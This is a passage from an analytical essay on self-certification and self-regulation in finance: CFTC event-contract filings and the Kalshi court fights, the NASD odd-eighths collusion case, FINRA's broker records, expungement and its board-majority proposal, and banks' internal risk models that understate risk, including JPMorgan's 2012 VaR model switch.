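Less than eight weeks later, on July 24, the agency's Division of Market Oversight warned exchanges that some of their filings were too broad because they were templates covering many possible contracts. An exchange might, for example, certify a contract on whether a company will announce a product by a certain date, and fill in the company, product and date later. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Self-Certification of Event Contracts* explains that different versions could rely on different data sources or settlement methods. Staff could not tell whether the exchange had properly evaluated each version, according to the announcement in Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026).

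The June change dealt with duplicate documents, so it doesn't contradict the July warning. But the templates raise a more basic problem than a shortage of staff, because self-certification assumes that the exchange has examined the product, even if the government hasn't. If an exchange certifies contracts before deciding their details, perhaps nobody has examined them. The advisory told exchanges to stop filing broad templates and explained when they could certify related contracts as a class or ask for approval.

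### Regulation by non-enforcement

Beylin accuses the CFTC of regulating by doing nothing. An exchange certifies its event contracts as swaps, a broad category of derivatives that Dodd-Frank placed under the CFTC, and the agency accepts this without a formal decision. He argues that opponents then have nothing to challenge in court, because courts review only final agency decisions. Kalshi, by contrast, could sue when the CFTC banned its election contracts. An agency that wants to avoid being overruled therefore has a reason to let doubtful products through.

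Beylin doubts that many of these contracts are swaps. In 2012 the CFTC and the SEC jointly wrote that the term doesn't cover transactions that consumers make primarily for personal, family or household purposes, and he thinks this excludes bets that people make for entertainment. Other contracts may be securities, which would put them under the SEC's stricter rules on matters such as paid promotion. The statute gives the SEC jurisdiction over swaps on events that directly affect the finances of a single company that issues securities. A contract on how many cars Tesla delivers seems to fit. Beylin applies the same reasoning to a Knicks game, because a listed company owns the team, but a single game's effect on that company's finances is much harder to see.

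Beylin has a good point about procedure, even if he is wrong about the definitions. The CFTC insisted in court that event contracts were swaps, and only later asked for public comment on the question. Meanwhile, businesses and customers came to rely on the exchange's answer, which Beylin warns will be politically difficult for a later administration to reverse.

The statutory definition of a swap includes any contract that becomes "commonly known to the trade as a swap". Beylin describes an argument by Robert Schwartz, a former CFTC general counsel, that event contracts now meet this test because exchanges have certified them as swaps for long enough. If courts accept this argument, an exchange could help make a contract legally a swap by repeatedly certifying it as one.

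Defenders of the system reply that Congress chose this design. Quintenz and Mersinger both stressed that the law allows event contracts by default and that the commission has to act to stop one. Mersinger blamed the agency for the uncertainty because it had known for years that exchanges wanted to list election contracts, yet in 13 years it had not written rules to explain which ones were acceptable. She added that exchanges usually discuss new products with CFTC staff before certifying them. The CFTC can also act against a contract after an exchange lists it.

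These are fair points about the special rule, but they don't address Beylin's main complaint. The commission may lawfully stay silent about the public interest. But whether a contract is a swap is a question of law, and if the exchange gets it wrong, the certification is false. Oversight after listing also depends on the agency being willing to use its powers. The commission had essentially the same powers in 2021, 2023 and 2025. It was ready to ban football contracts that only professionals could trade, but later it let the public trade on sports. The change in the commission's attitude explains this reversal better than anything in the exchanges' filings.

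### The fight with the states

The definition of a swap matters because Congress gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps on registered exchanges. Kalshi and the CFTC argue that this jurisdiction displaces state gambling law. If they are right, an exchange can give the CFTC one business day's notice and then offer sports contracts in Texas and California, which ban sports betting. Beylin adds that the exchange avoids the license fees and taxes that gambling companies generally pay, and can serve 18-year-olds in states where gamblers must be 21.

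Federal appeals courts disagree about whether states can apply their gambling laws to Kalshi's sports contracts. The Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi against New Jersey in April 2026. In August, the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada and held that trading the contracts is gambling, as CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* reported. In September, the Sixth Circuit held in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026) that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts are swaps. The court added that even if they are, federal law does not override the gambling laws of Ohio or Tennessee.

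New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Another 39 states, the District of Columbia and the NFL urged the court to take the case (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). By early November the justices had three petitions in two of the appeals court cases, according to Vladeck's *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026). Vladeck also reports that the CFTC sued Utah in late October to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and that Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies a day later. New York wants a temporary ban on Kalshi's event contracts and $36 billion in damages, according to Markets Media.

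Customers had been trading sports contracts for more than a year before the first of these appeals courts ruled. Until then, the exchanges' own certification settled, in practice, whether customers could trade. The judges were not bound by it and interpreted the statute for themselves, and the states checked the exchanges more actively than the federal supervisor did. But a state that wins in court now has to shut down an established business with paying customers, which is harder than keeping a new one out.

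### Rules that followed the market

The CFTC began to write broader rules in March 2026, when it asked for public comments on prediction markets. Its June proposal would replace the blanket ban in Regulation 40.11 with the statute's two questions of whether a contract involves a listed activity and, if so, whether it is contrary to the public interest. To judge the public interest, the agency would consider how much useful information the contract's price provides, how the contract might threaten the market's integrity, and whether the exchange can police it. Contracts on games of pure chance would probably fail this test, while some sports contracts could pass.

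The proposal gives a lot of weight to the value of information. As evidence, the CFTC quotes a paper by Anthony Diercks and colleagues, in a Federal Reserve series, which suggests that Kalshi's prices may reflect the range of plausible outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives do. But that study concerns economic forecasts, and most prediction market revenue comes from sports. Beylin would ask exchanges for evidence that businesses need the contract. He notes that before CME launched its weather contracts, it interviewed utility companies to learn at what temperature people turn on heating or air conditioning. An exchange that had done similar research could attach it to the certification.

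*CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the CFTC excluded licensed sportsbooks from its definition of a swap and proposed to write event contracts into it. The exclusion addresses a problem with the agency's position. Beylin had pointed out that if a sports bet is a swap, millions of ordinary customers of companies like Caesars and FanDuel have been breaking federal law, because the law generally lets only businesses and people with at least $10 million trade swaps outside a registered exchange. Under the CFTC's solution, nearly the same bet counts as a swap on Kalshi and as gambling at a sportsbook.

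The commission approved its final rule on public interest determinations on December 4, 2026, amending Regulation 40.11 and adding an appendix (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). Within days of the approval, a lawyer for Kalshi argued that the rule made the Ninth Circuit's decision for Nevada moot (Sieroty, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, 2026).

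## The brokers' own regulator: NASD and FINRA

Exchanges like CME and Kalshi certify products they are about to sell. The NASD and its successor FINRA judge other firms, and those firms fund the regulator and fill many of its board seats. The worst failure in this system came to light in 1994, when two finance professors noticed that some prices were missing.

### The missing odd eighths

At the time, the NASD both policed brokers and owned Nasdaq, the electronic market where investors traded Apple, Intel and Microsoft. Nasdaq dealers quoted two prices for each stock, a bid at which they would buy and a higher ask at which they would sell. Customers paid dealers the gap between the two, called the spread. Many dealers competed in every popular stock, so spreads should have been narrow.

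Stock prices then moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar (12.5 cents). In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994) examined quotes from 1991 for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and 100 similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges. Quotes ending in an odd eighth (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8) were common on the two exchanges, but Nasdaq dealers almost never used them for 70 of the 100 stocks.

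If every dealer quotes only in even eighths, the spread can't fall below 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares at $20.25 and immediately sold them at $20 would lose $250. If one dealer raised its bid by an eighth, the customer would lose $125 instead, and that dealer would win the trade. It was hard to see why no dealer did this in so many stocks unless they had some understanding that they wouldn't.

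Christie and Schultz had no direct evidence of an agreement. They checked whether differences in trading activity or people's habit of rounding could explain the pattern, and concluded that neither could. Sanford Grossman, Merton Miller and colleagues disagreed, arguing in *Clustering and Competition in Asset Markets* (1997) that prices bunch at round numbers in competitive markets too.

Several newspapers reported the findings on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Jeffrey Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on May 27. Dealers in Intel and Apple followed on the next trading day, nearly all of them together. Spreads in these stocks fell by almost half. A rounding habit is an unlikely explanation for the dealers' earlier quotes, because news coverage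 would probably not have ended such a habit overnight.

### What the SEC found in 1996

The Justice Department and the SEC both investigated. In July 1996, 24 large dealers settled a civil antitrust case and agreed to record samples of their traders' phone calls. Dealers later paid investors about $1 billion to settle a class action.

In August 1996, the SEC brought a case against the NASD itself. The SEC found that dealers had followed a pricing convention about when to use odd eighths, and had harassed or refused to trade with dealers who broke it. The industry was policing itself quite effectively, but its purpose was to keep prices up. According to the SEC, the NASD had enough information by 1990 to start asking questions but didn't investigate. It had also neglected complaints that dealers were refusing to honor their own quotes. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority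 Governance Rules* (2026) recounts the SEC's conclusion that dealers had exercised undue influence over the NASD's regulatory work.

The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings and accepted 14 undertakings. It had to:

- give public and other non-industry members at least half of the seats on its board and main committees
- let its professional staff decide which cases to investigate and prosecute
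- keep an internal audit function, independent of management, that reported to a committee with a non-industry majority
- build a better record of orders and trades, so that staff could reconstruct what dealers had done
- spend an extra $100 million on enforcement and market surveillance over five years

The NASD had already begun to separate policing brokers from running Nasdaq. In 1996, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman, it created a subsidiary, NASD Regulation, to police brokers.

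Trading costs fell again in 1997. Michael Barclay, Christie, Harris and colleagues (1999), in *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks*, studied the first 100 stocks to come under new SEC rules on handling orders. The rules let ordinary investors compete with dealers by posting their own prices, and made dealers show the public the better prices they had been offering on private trading systems. Spreads fell by about 30%, and the study found no sign that the market worked worse in other ways.

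The falls in spreads are strong evidence that the old arrangements had been expensive for investors, but they don't show whether reforming its board made the NASD a better regulator. The first fall followed bad publicity, and the second followed SEC rules that increased competition.

The NASD ran the market and held all the quotes, and the SEC supervised the NASD, but the case began when two academics with access to the same data discovered the problem.

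### Brokers with records

Academics studying individual brokers had a similar advantage. FINRA's website BrokerCheck lets anyone look up a broker's past employers, customer complaints, criminal record and disciplinary history. The service grew out of a toll-free number for questions about brokers' disciplinary records, which Congress required the NASD to set up in 1990.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) uses BrokerCheck data on about 1.2 million people who had registered between 2005 and 2015. It calls all of them financial advisers, though many are brokers who only carry out trades. BrokerCheck has 23 categories of disclosure, some of which don't necessarily indicate wrongdoing, such as complaints that customers later dropped. The paper counts six categories as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement or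 award, final regulatory sanctions, and dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing.

About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record. They were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. On these figures, roughly 72 of every 100 advisers who committed misconduct would still be in the industry a year later, 50 at the same firm and 22 at a new one.

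Advisers who found new jobs took a pay cut of about 10% and tended to join firms whose staff already had more misconduct on their records. Nearly 20% of advisers at Oppenheimer had a misconduct record, compared with around 1% at some other large firms. Misconduct was also more common in counties with many elderly or less educated residents. Egan and his colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in customers who are unlikely to check an adviser's history, which would explain why a public database hasn't driven these firms out of business.

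A settlement doesn't prove misconduct, because a firm may settle a weak claim to avoid legal fees. But the median payment was $40,000, which is a lot for a nuisance claim. And if most settlements had nothing to do with misconduct, they would not predict future trouble so well.

The study shows that FINRA's own records already contained the information needed to identify many of the riskiest brokers. It doesn't show that a government agency would have done better than FINRA, since it has no comparison group of brokers under direct government supervision. FINRA economists Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin had reached a similar conclusion about the records in *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?* (2015). They used BrokerCheck data to rank brokers by their predicted risk of harming customers, and the riskiest 20% accounted for more than 55% of the cases of harm in their sample.

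FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, responded to this kind of research in a 2017 speech, *Protecting Investors from Bad Actors*, and promised closer supervision of high-risk brokers. FINRA can't expel brokers just because they are predicted to cause harm, since federal law requires it to follow fair procedures before it disciplines anybody. Instead, it has made such brokers more burdensome to employ. Since 2021, a firm has had to consult FINRA before it gives certain roles to someone with a recent criminal matter or at least two other serious events on their record. Under another rule, in force since January 2022, FINRA can require a firm with far more of these events than others of its size to set aside money that it can't spend without permission. This helps ensure that customers who win claims get paid.

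These rules target the pattern Egan and his colleagues found, in which brokers with misconduct records gather at the same firms. The rules were introduced about five years after the first version of the study circulated in 2016, and they apply only within FINRA's jurisdiction. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, by Colleen Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson (2022), showed that some people who leave the brokerage industry with serious misconduct on their records go on selling financial products under other regulators, such as state insurance departments.

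### Deleting complaints from the record

BrokerCheck is useful only if its records are complete, but brokers can ask to have customer complaints removed, a process called expungement. A broker normally takes the request to arbitrators in FINRA's forum for disputes between customers and brokers. Under FINRA's rules, the arbitrators should recommend removal only if the claim was false or clearly mistaken, or if the broker had nothing to do with the events. A court must then confirm the decision.

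Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, studied 6,660 expungement requests from 2007 to 2016. Arbitrators granted about 70% of the requests they decided. Brokers who obtained expungements were later 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If arbitrators had removed only baseless complaints, these brokers should have behaved about as well as other brokers.

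The type of work could explain part of this difference. A broker who sells risky products to the public will attract more complaints, justified or not, than one who trades for pension funds. Even so, the deleted complaints contained information that a new customer or employer would have wanted. In their earlier research, Egan and his colleagues also could not count misconduct that had already disappeared from BrokerCheck.

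The way hearings worked contributed a lot to the high success rate. Many requests came after the customer had settled. Customers who had been paid had little reason to come back and argue, so the arbitrators heard only the broker's side. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, reported in 2013 that arbitrators had granted expungement in about nine out of ten cases that ended in a settlement or an agreed award, and even more often in the later years of its data. Some brokers also filed new claims against their own employers, who often didn't object, and asked for $1 in damages to qualify for a cheap hearing before a single arbitrator.

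FINRA told arbitrators that expungement was an "extraordinary remedy" and changed its rules in stages. In 2014 it banned brokers from making a settlement conditional on the customer not opposing expungement. In 2020 it raised the fees for the $1 claims. It then proposed a broader reform but withdrew it in 2021, and the SEC approved a revised version in April 2023. Since October 2023, a request filed separately from the customer's case goes to three randomly chosen arbitrators with special training, who must agree unanimously. The broker has to file within two or three years, depending on how the complaint ended. State regulators are notified and can take part, so someone may now oppose the request.

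Those changes are sensible and address the weaknesses critics had identified. But the process was already producing lopsided results by 2007, at least 16 years before the changes. Honigsberg and Jacob's data end before any of the main reforms, so their 70% doesn't measure the current success rate.

### FINRA's strengths and the SEC's supervision

FINRA deserves credit for making it possible for outsiders to do this research. BrokerCheck gives the public far more information about individual brokers than people can easily find about most professionals. FINRA also runs TRACE, which publishes the prices of corporate bond trades. The NASD launched it in 2002 after pressure from the SEC. Before TRACE, customers often had no way to know whether a dealer's price was fair. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Hendrik Bessembinder, William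 Maxwell and Kumar Venkataraman, 2006) estimated that trading costs fell by about half for the bonds TRACE covered.

FINRA also punishes large members. In 2021 it imposed what was then its largest penalty, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million over misleading information, system outages and other failures. FINRA examines more than 3,000 firms and watches trading across the stock and options markets for manipulation.

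The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its programs and hears appeals from its disciplinary decisions. FINRA has relied on this supervision in answering constitutional lawsuits, according to PIABA's *Plaintiff’s Bar Urges FINRA To Reject Industry’s Arbitration Recs*.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. Its first report, *Opportunities Exist to Improve SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2012), found that the SEC regularly checked FINRA's examination and enforcement work but had paid little or no attention to some other areas, including governance and executive pay. The SEC had concentrated on the programs that affected investors most directly.

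This had improved by 2018, when the GAO found that the SEC's inspections of FINRA's governance generally followed the SEC's internal guidance. That was a fairly narrow test, since staff can follow a procedure without finding the problems that matter. In December 2021, the GAO still concluded that the SEC could do more to achieve its own goals for overseeing FINRA. The SEC has also missed problems in its own front-line inspections, as the Madoff fraud showed.

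### The proposal to give the industry a majority

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC for permission to reverse one of the best-known reforms of 1996, so that securities industry representatives would outnumber public representatives on its board.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive, according to FINRA. Bureaucracy Times gives the permitted range as 16 to 25 members, including the chief executive. Member firms elect some of the industry governors. According to a later SEC description, FINRA's original 2007 structure reserved seven seats for firms of different sizes.

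Under the proposal, the board would have between 13 and 20 members, and the industry would have one or two more seats than the public. Bureaucracy Times reports that public governors would make up between 41.7% and 47.4% of the two groups combined, which implies the following boards at either end of the range:

| | Industry | Public | Chief executive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board in January 2026 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 23 |
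| Smallest proposed board | 7 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Largest proposed board | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |

On the largest board, the industry would have a lead of one seat and hold exactly half of the total, so it would need the chief executive or a public governor to win a vote. On the smallest, it would have a lead of two and could win without either.

Industry governors could also hold a majority on the executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees. The audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six.

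FINRA argues that the new structure would be more efficient, draw better on industry expertise, and represent firms of more sizes and types. It also says the reasons for the old structure have largely disappeared. The NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, so FINRA, its successor, does not own the market whose dealers it regulates. Professional staff make enforcement decisions, and independent adjudicators hear disciplinary cases without member involvement. Internal auditors and the SEC would continue to oversee FINRA.

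The sale of Nasdaq is a serious argument because it removed the conflict of interest that contributed most to the scandal. But the SEC also found in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over the body that was supposed to police them, and FINRA still polices the firms that would gain a board majority. The staff's independence in individual cases only partly addresses this problem, because the board also approves rule proposals before they go to the SEC, and many of the failures with problem brokers and expungement came from weak rules rather than from interference in particular cases.

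The change to the nominating committee may matter more than the seat count. FINRA's board appoints the public governors from the committee's nominees. If the industry controlled both the board and the committee, it could choose who represents the public. It could favor candidates who were unlikely to cause trouble, without picking anyone obviously unsuitable.

Critics think this already happens to some degree. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* found that many public governors had joined the board after long careers in the securities industry, and that few were known mainly as investor advocates. InvestmentNews' *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors* repeated two of the report's examples, governors who also sat on the boards of Legg Mason and Blackstone, which rely on brokers to sell their products. If PIABA is right, the current public majority protects investors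 less than its size would lead one to expect, and FINRA would be giving up a weaker protection than it appears. PIABA recommended appointing more investor advocates.

In 2010, someone objected to a plan for choosing the chair of the subsidiary that ran FINRA's arbitration forum. FINRA replied that its public majority "will be able to represent the interests of the investing public" (SEC, 2010). It would need a different answer to the same objection under the new structure.

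In June 2026 the present board approved four proposals to reduce burdens on member firms, including longer gaps between inspections of some small offices and permanent permission for firms to inspect offices remotely (FINRA (2026)). The proposals are part of FINRA Forward, an overhaul of its rules that began in 2025. Waddell (2026), in *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*, reported complaints about the overhaul from both investor advocates and the industry. PIABA's executive director called recent FINRA notices "lengthy, unwieldy and ambiguous", while the head of a bond dealers' group wanted to be sure that the overhaul would produce real changes to the rules. Since firms can already win concessions from a board with a public majority, it isn't clear which decisions they would need their own majority to improve.

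The better case for the proposal is one of principle. Peirce complained that FINRA had stopped being self-regulation because its members could no longer hold it to account. That complaint would lose some force if members controlled the board. But accountability to members is what went wrong at the NASD, and the proposal does nothing to make FINRA more accountable to Congress or the public. More industry seats would make sense alongside a stronger supervisor, but the SEC is short of commissioners. Green (2026), in *SEC quorum rule could fast-track RIA performance fee proposal*, reported in October that a single commissioner can now act for the whole agency in some circumstances. The president sent the Senate nominations for the empty seats in November, according to Almazora (2026), in *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC’s empty commission seats*.

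FINRA needs two decisions from the SEC, one on the rule change and one on a separate application for relief from the 1996 undertaking about the membership of its board and committees. The SEC published notice of the rule change on November 10 and set a December 4 deadline for comments. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page listed no decision as of late November. By law, the agency has 45 days from publication in the Federal Register to approve the change, reject it or open formal proceedings, and it can extend this to 90 days. Formal proceedings could delay the decision until summer 2027.

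## Banks that calculate their own risk

Large banks have more freedom than FINRA's members, who want more say over the body that judges them but would still not judge themselves. With their supervisor's permission, large banks estimate how risky their own loans and trades are, and those estimates determine how much capital they must hold. An AI developer that tests its own model against a capability threshold is in a similar position, because the result determines which safeguards it needs. In banking, researchers have been able to compare the estimates with later outcomes.

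Capital is the money that shareholders have put into a bank, plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks tend to hold less of it than would be best for society, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout shift part of the risk to others. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, therefore agrees on minimum standards, which national authorities turn into law.

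### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

Under the first Basel agreement, in 1988, a bank generally had to hold €8 million of capital for every €100 million it lent to companies, regardless of how risky the borrower was. Basel II, which German banks adopted in 2007, let banks either keep roughly the same fixed requirements, known as the standard approach, or ask to use internal models. The rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), let approved banks estimate how likely a borrower is to default, how much of the loan they would then lose, and how much the borrower would owe at the time. In a simpler version, the bank estimates only the likelihood of default.

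The bank puts its estimates into a formula that produces a risk weight, and then calculates:

capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

Suppose a bank has a €100 million loan to a large company with two and a half years left, and would lose 45% of the money in a default. The bank estimates a 1% chance of default within a year. The formula first calculates the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. That share is about 14%. The formula then subtracts the 1% the bank expects in an average year, because the rules cover expected losses separately, and multiplies the result by the 45% loss and by about 1.26 to reflect the length of the loan. The bank must hold about €7.39 million in capital.

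If the bank instead estimates a 0.5% chance of default, the bad-year share falls to just under 10% and the capital to €5.57 million. The bank has freed €1.82 million, about a quarter of the requirement, and the loan is exactly the same. The Basel II weights in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) give these results for the €100 million loan:

| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital |
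|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €2.37 million |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.57 million |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.39 million |
| 4.00% | 139.58% | €11.17 million |
| 5.00% | 149.86% | €11.99 million |
| Standard approach, any estimate | 100% | €8.00 million |

Lowering an estimate from 5% to 4% saves the bank €0.82 million, less than half of what it saves by lowering one from 1% to 0.5%. Banks therefore gain most from small reductions in the estimates for their safest borrowers.

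Supervisors check banks' own risk models. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before using it to set capital. Supervisors examined each model before approving it, and the bank had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

### Default estimates that came out too low

German banks switched to internal models one group of loans at a time, over as long as five years, because each model needed approval. During those years, the same bank held capital based on its own default estimates for some loans and fixed capital charges for others, but reported estimates for both. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this overlap to test whether banks estimated risk differently when the estimates affected their capital requirements. They had central bank data on loans of at least €1.5 million from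 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 used internal models, but these made about half of the loans.

For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance of default within a year were 22% to 29% lower when they counted toward required capital. Differences in collateral or loan terms can't explain the gap, because all the banks were estimating the same probability. Correcting the gap would have raised the capital required for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

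The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. For the quarter of model-based loans they rated safest, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default within a year, but 0.53% did. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of their model-based loans. The period included a deep recession, when even models built in good faith might have predicted too few defaults. But the estimates stayed too low through the recovery, while those for the same banks' other loans were about right or slightly too high.

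The approved models were better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones than the models still waiting for approval, but they underestimated the probability of default. Banks don't seem to have revised old estimates, since these barely changed when a loan moved to the new system. The underestimation was worse in loans granted during the year after the reform than in those from the year before, possibly because staff left unfavorable information about new borrowers, such as doubts about the management, out of the models.

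A more innocent explanation is that banks attracted the borrowers whose risk they had underestimated. When several banks compete for a customer, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms, so its loan book could fill up with such borrowers even if it never meant to mislead anybody. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but they found that banks charged more interest on the model-based loans, an average of 8.8% against 7.9% on the others, so the banks apparently recognized the risk when they set prices. This evidence is weaker than the default estimates because the researchers had to infer interest rates from other data for a fairly small sample. Supervisors couldn't easily make the same comparison, because they didn't see the interest rates.

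In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared US banks' estimates of default risk on large loans that several banks shared. They used regulators' data on 14,870 loans and 15 banks, from mid-2010 to late 2013, and measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

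Differences like these don't prove cheating. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, finds that lenders disagree more about larger loans, and that part of the disagreement comes from their choice of credit models. But Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans with a median estimate of 0.70%. The link was stronger for privately owned borrowers, about which outsiders know less, and for loans that made up more of the bank's portfolio. It also held when they compared each bank with itself over time, so lasting differences in how relaxed banks are about risk don't fully explain it.

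The study doesn't use actual defaults, so it can't show which bank's estimates were right. Some of the banks were also in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet determine how much capital they had to hold. They still had reason to develop favorable models, but they wouldn't benefit until later. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), keeps the main finding that banks with less capital report less risk.

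### Checking trading estimates over 250 days

Banks also estimate how much they could lose on the stocks, bonds, currencies and other assets they trade. The usual measure is value-at-risk (VaR). For regulatory tests, VaR is a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If a bank reports a VaR of $10 million and loses $12 million the next day, regulators call this an exception, or breach. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce about 2.5 breaches.

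The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) penalized banks whose losses exceeded their VaR too often. Under the rules of the time, a bank multiplied its one-day VaR by the square root of 10 to get a ten-day figure, then held at least three times that amount in capital. A one-day VaR of $10 million therefore required at least $95 million or so of capital. Every quarter, the bank counted the days in the past 12 months when its losses had exceeded its one-day VaR, and the multiplier of three rose if there were five or more.

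The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current version, uses the same cut-offs with different multipliers, because it applies them to a different measure of loss. The probabilities below follow from the committee's 1996 tables:

| | Green: 0–4 breaches | Yellow (now amber): 5–9 | Red: 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier in 1996 | 3.00 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Multiplier now | 1.50 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 2.00 |
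| Chance of this result if VaR covers 99% of days, as it should | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| Chance if it covers 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| Chance if it covers 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

No single cut-off would work well. Failing models at five breaches would reject about one accurate model in nine, while failing them only at ten would pass nearly all models that cover only 98% of days. The committee therefore created the middle zone, where the bank has to persuade its supervisor that the model is sound or accept a higher multiplier. In the red zone, the increase is automatic, and the supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model. Under the current rules, a day with missing data counts as a breach, so missing records can't improve a bank's score. An individual trading desk with more than 12 breaches in a year must go back to the standard approach.

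If daily results follow a bell curve, a VaR that covers 97% of days instead of 99% is about 20% too low. The table shows that a year of results would expose a bank that understated its risk by this much about seven times out of eight.

The penalty is mild, however. Under the 1996 multipliers, a bank that understates its VaR by 20% and has seven breaches holds 0.80 × 3.65 = 2.92 times its true VaR (scaled to ten days), slightly less than the 3.00 an honest bank holds in the green zone. With eight breaches, it holds the same as the honest bank. It also keeps what it saved by holding less capital before the breaches added up. The committee chose the increases to bring a weak model back up to the 99% standard, so they mostly correct the error without punishing it. The main deterrents are the extra scrutiny and the threat of losing permission to use the model.

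### Under-reporting when capital is short

A bank that is short of capital may find it worthwhile to report too little risk now and face a higher capital multiplier later, when new capital may be cheaper. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested this on 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe, using 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. The study counted breaches, the days when a bank's losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk (VaR), because an honest bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher VaR and still have a breach on only one day in 100.

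The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the 0.63 that an accurate model would produce. But they averaged only 0.09 a quarter from 2002 to 2006, when they seem to have overstated their risk, and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. UBS had 25 breaches in a single quarter.

A bank whose capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more breaches that quarter, about twice the average number. With some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%. The effect was several times larger in the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when supervisors most needed reliable figures from banks.

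Another possible explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis, and so lost capital and had poor models at the same time. To separate this from deliberate under-reporting, the study compared banks near the edge of the green zone. A bank that already expects to land in the yellow zone has less to lose from another breach, though its model is probably no worse than that of a bank just inside the green zone. Banks that had four to eight breaches in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

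The difference is striking, but only 24 observations fall on the yellow side. Breaches also tend to cluster, because markets often stay volatile for weeks. Excluding banks far from the line shrinks the gap only slightly, and the effect of low capital was stronger on the yellow side. All three studies use different data and find the same link between scarce capital and low estimates, so coincidence or poor modeling is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

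### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, was over its VaR limit. Its London traders held very large positions in credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. That brought the office back under its limit, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

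The losses came to about $6.2 billion. When JPMorgan announced the first $2 billion in May, it also went back to the old model, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

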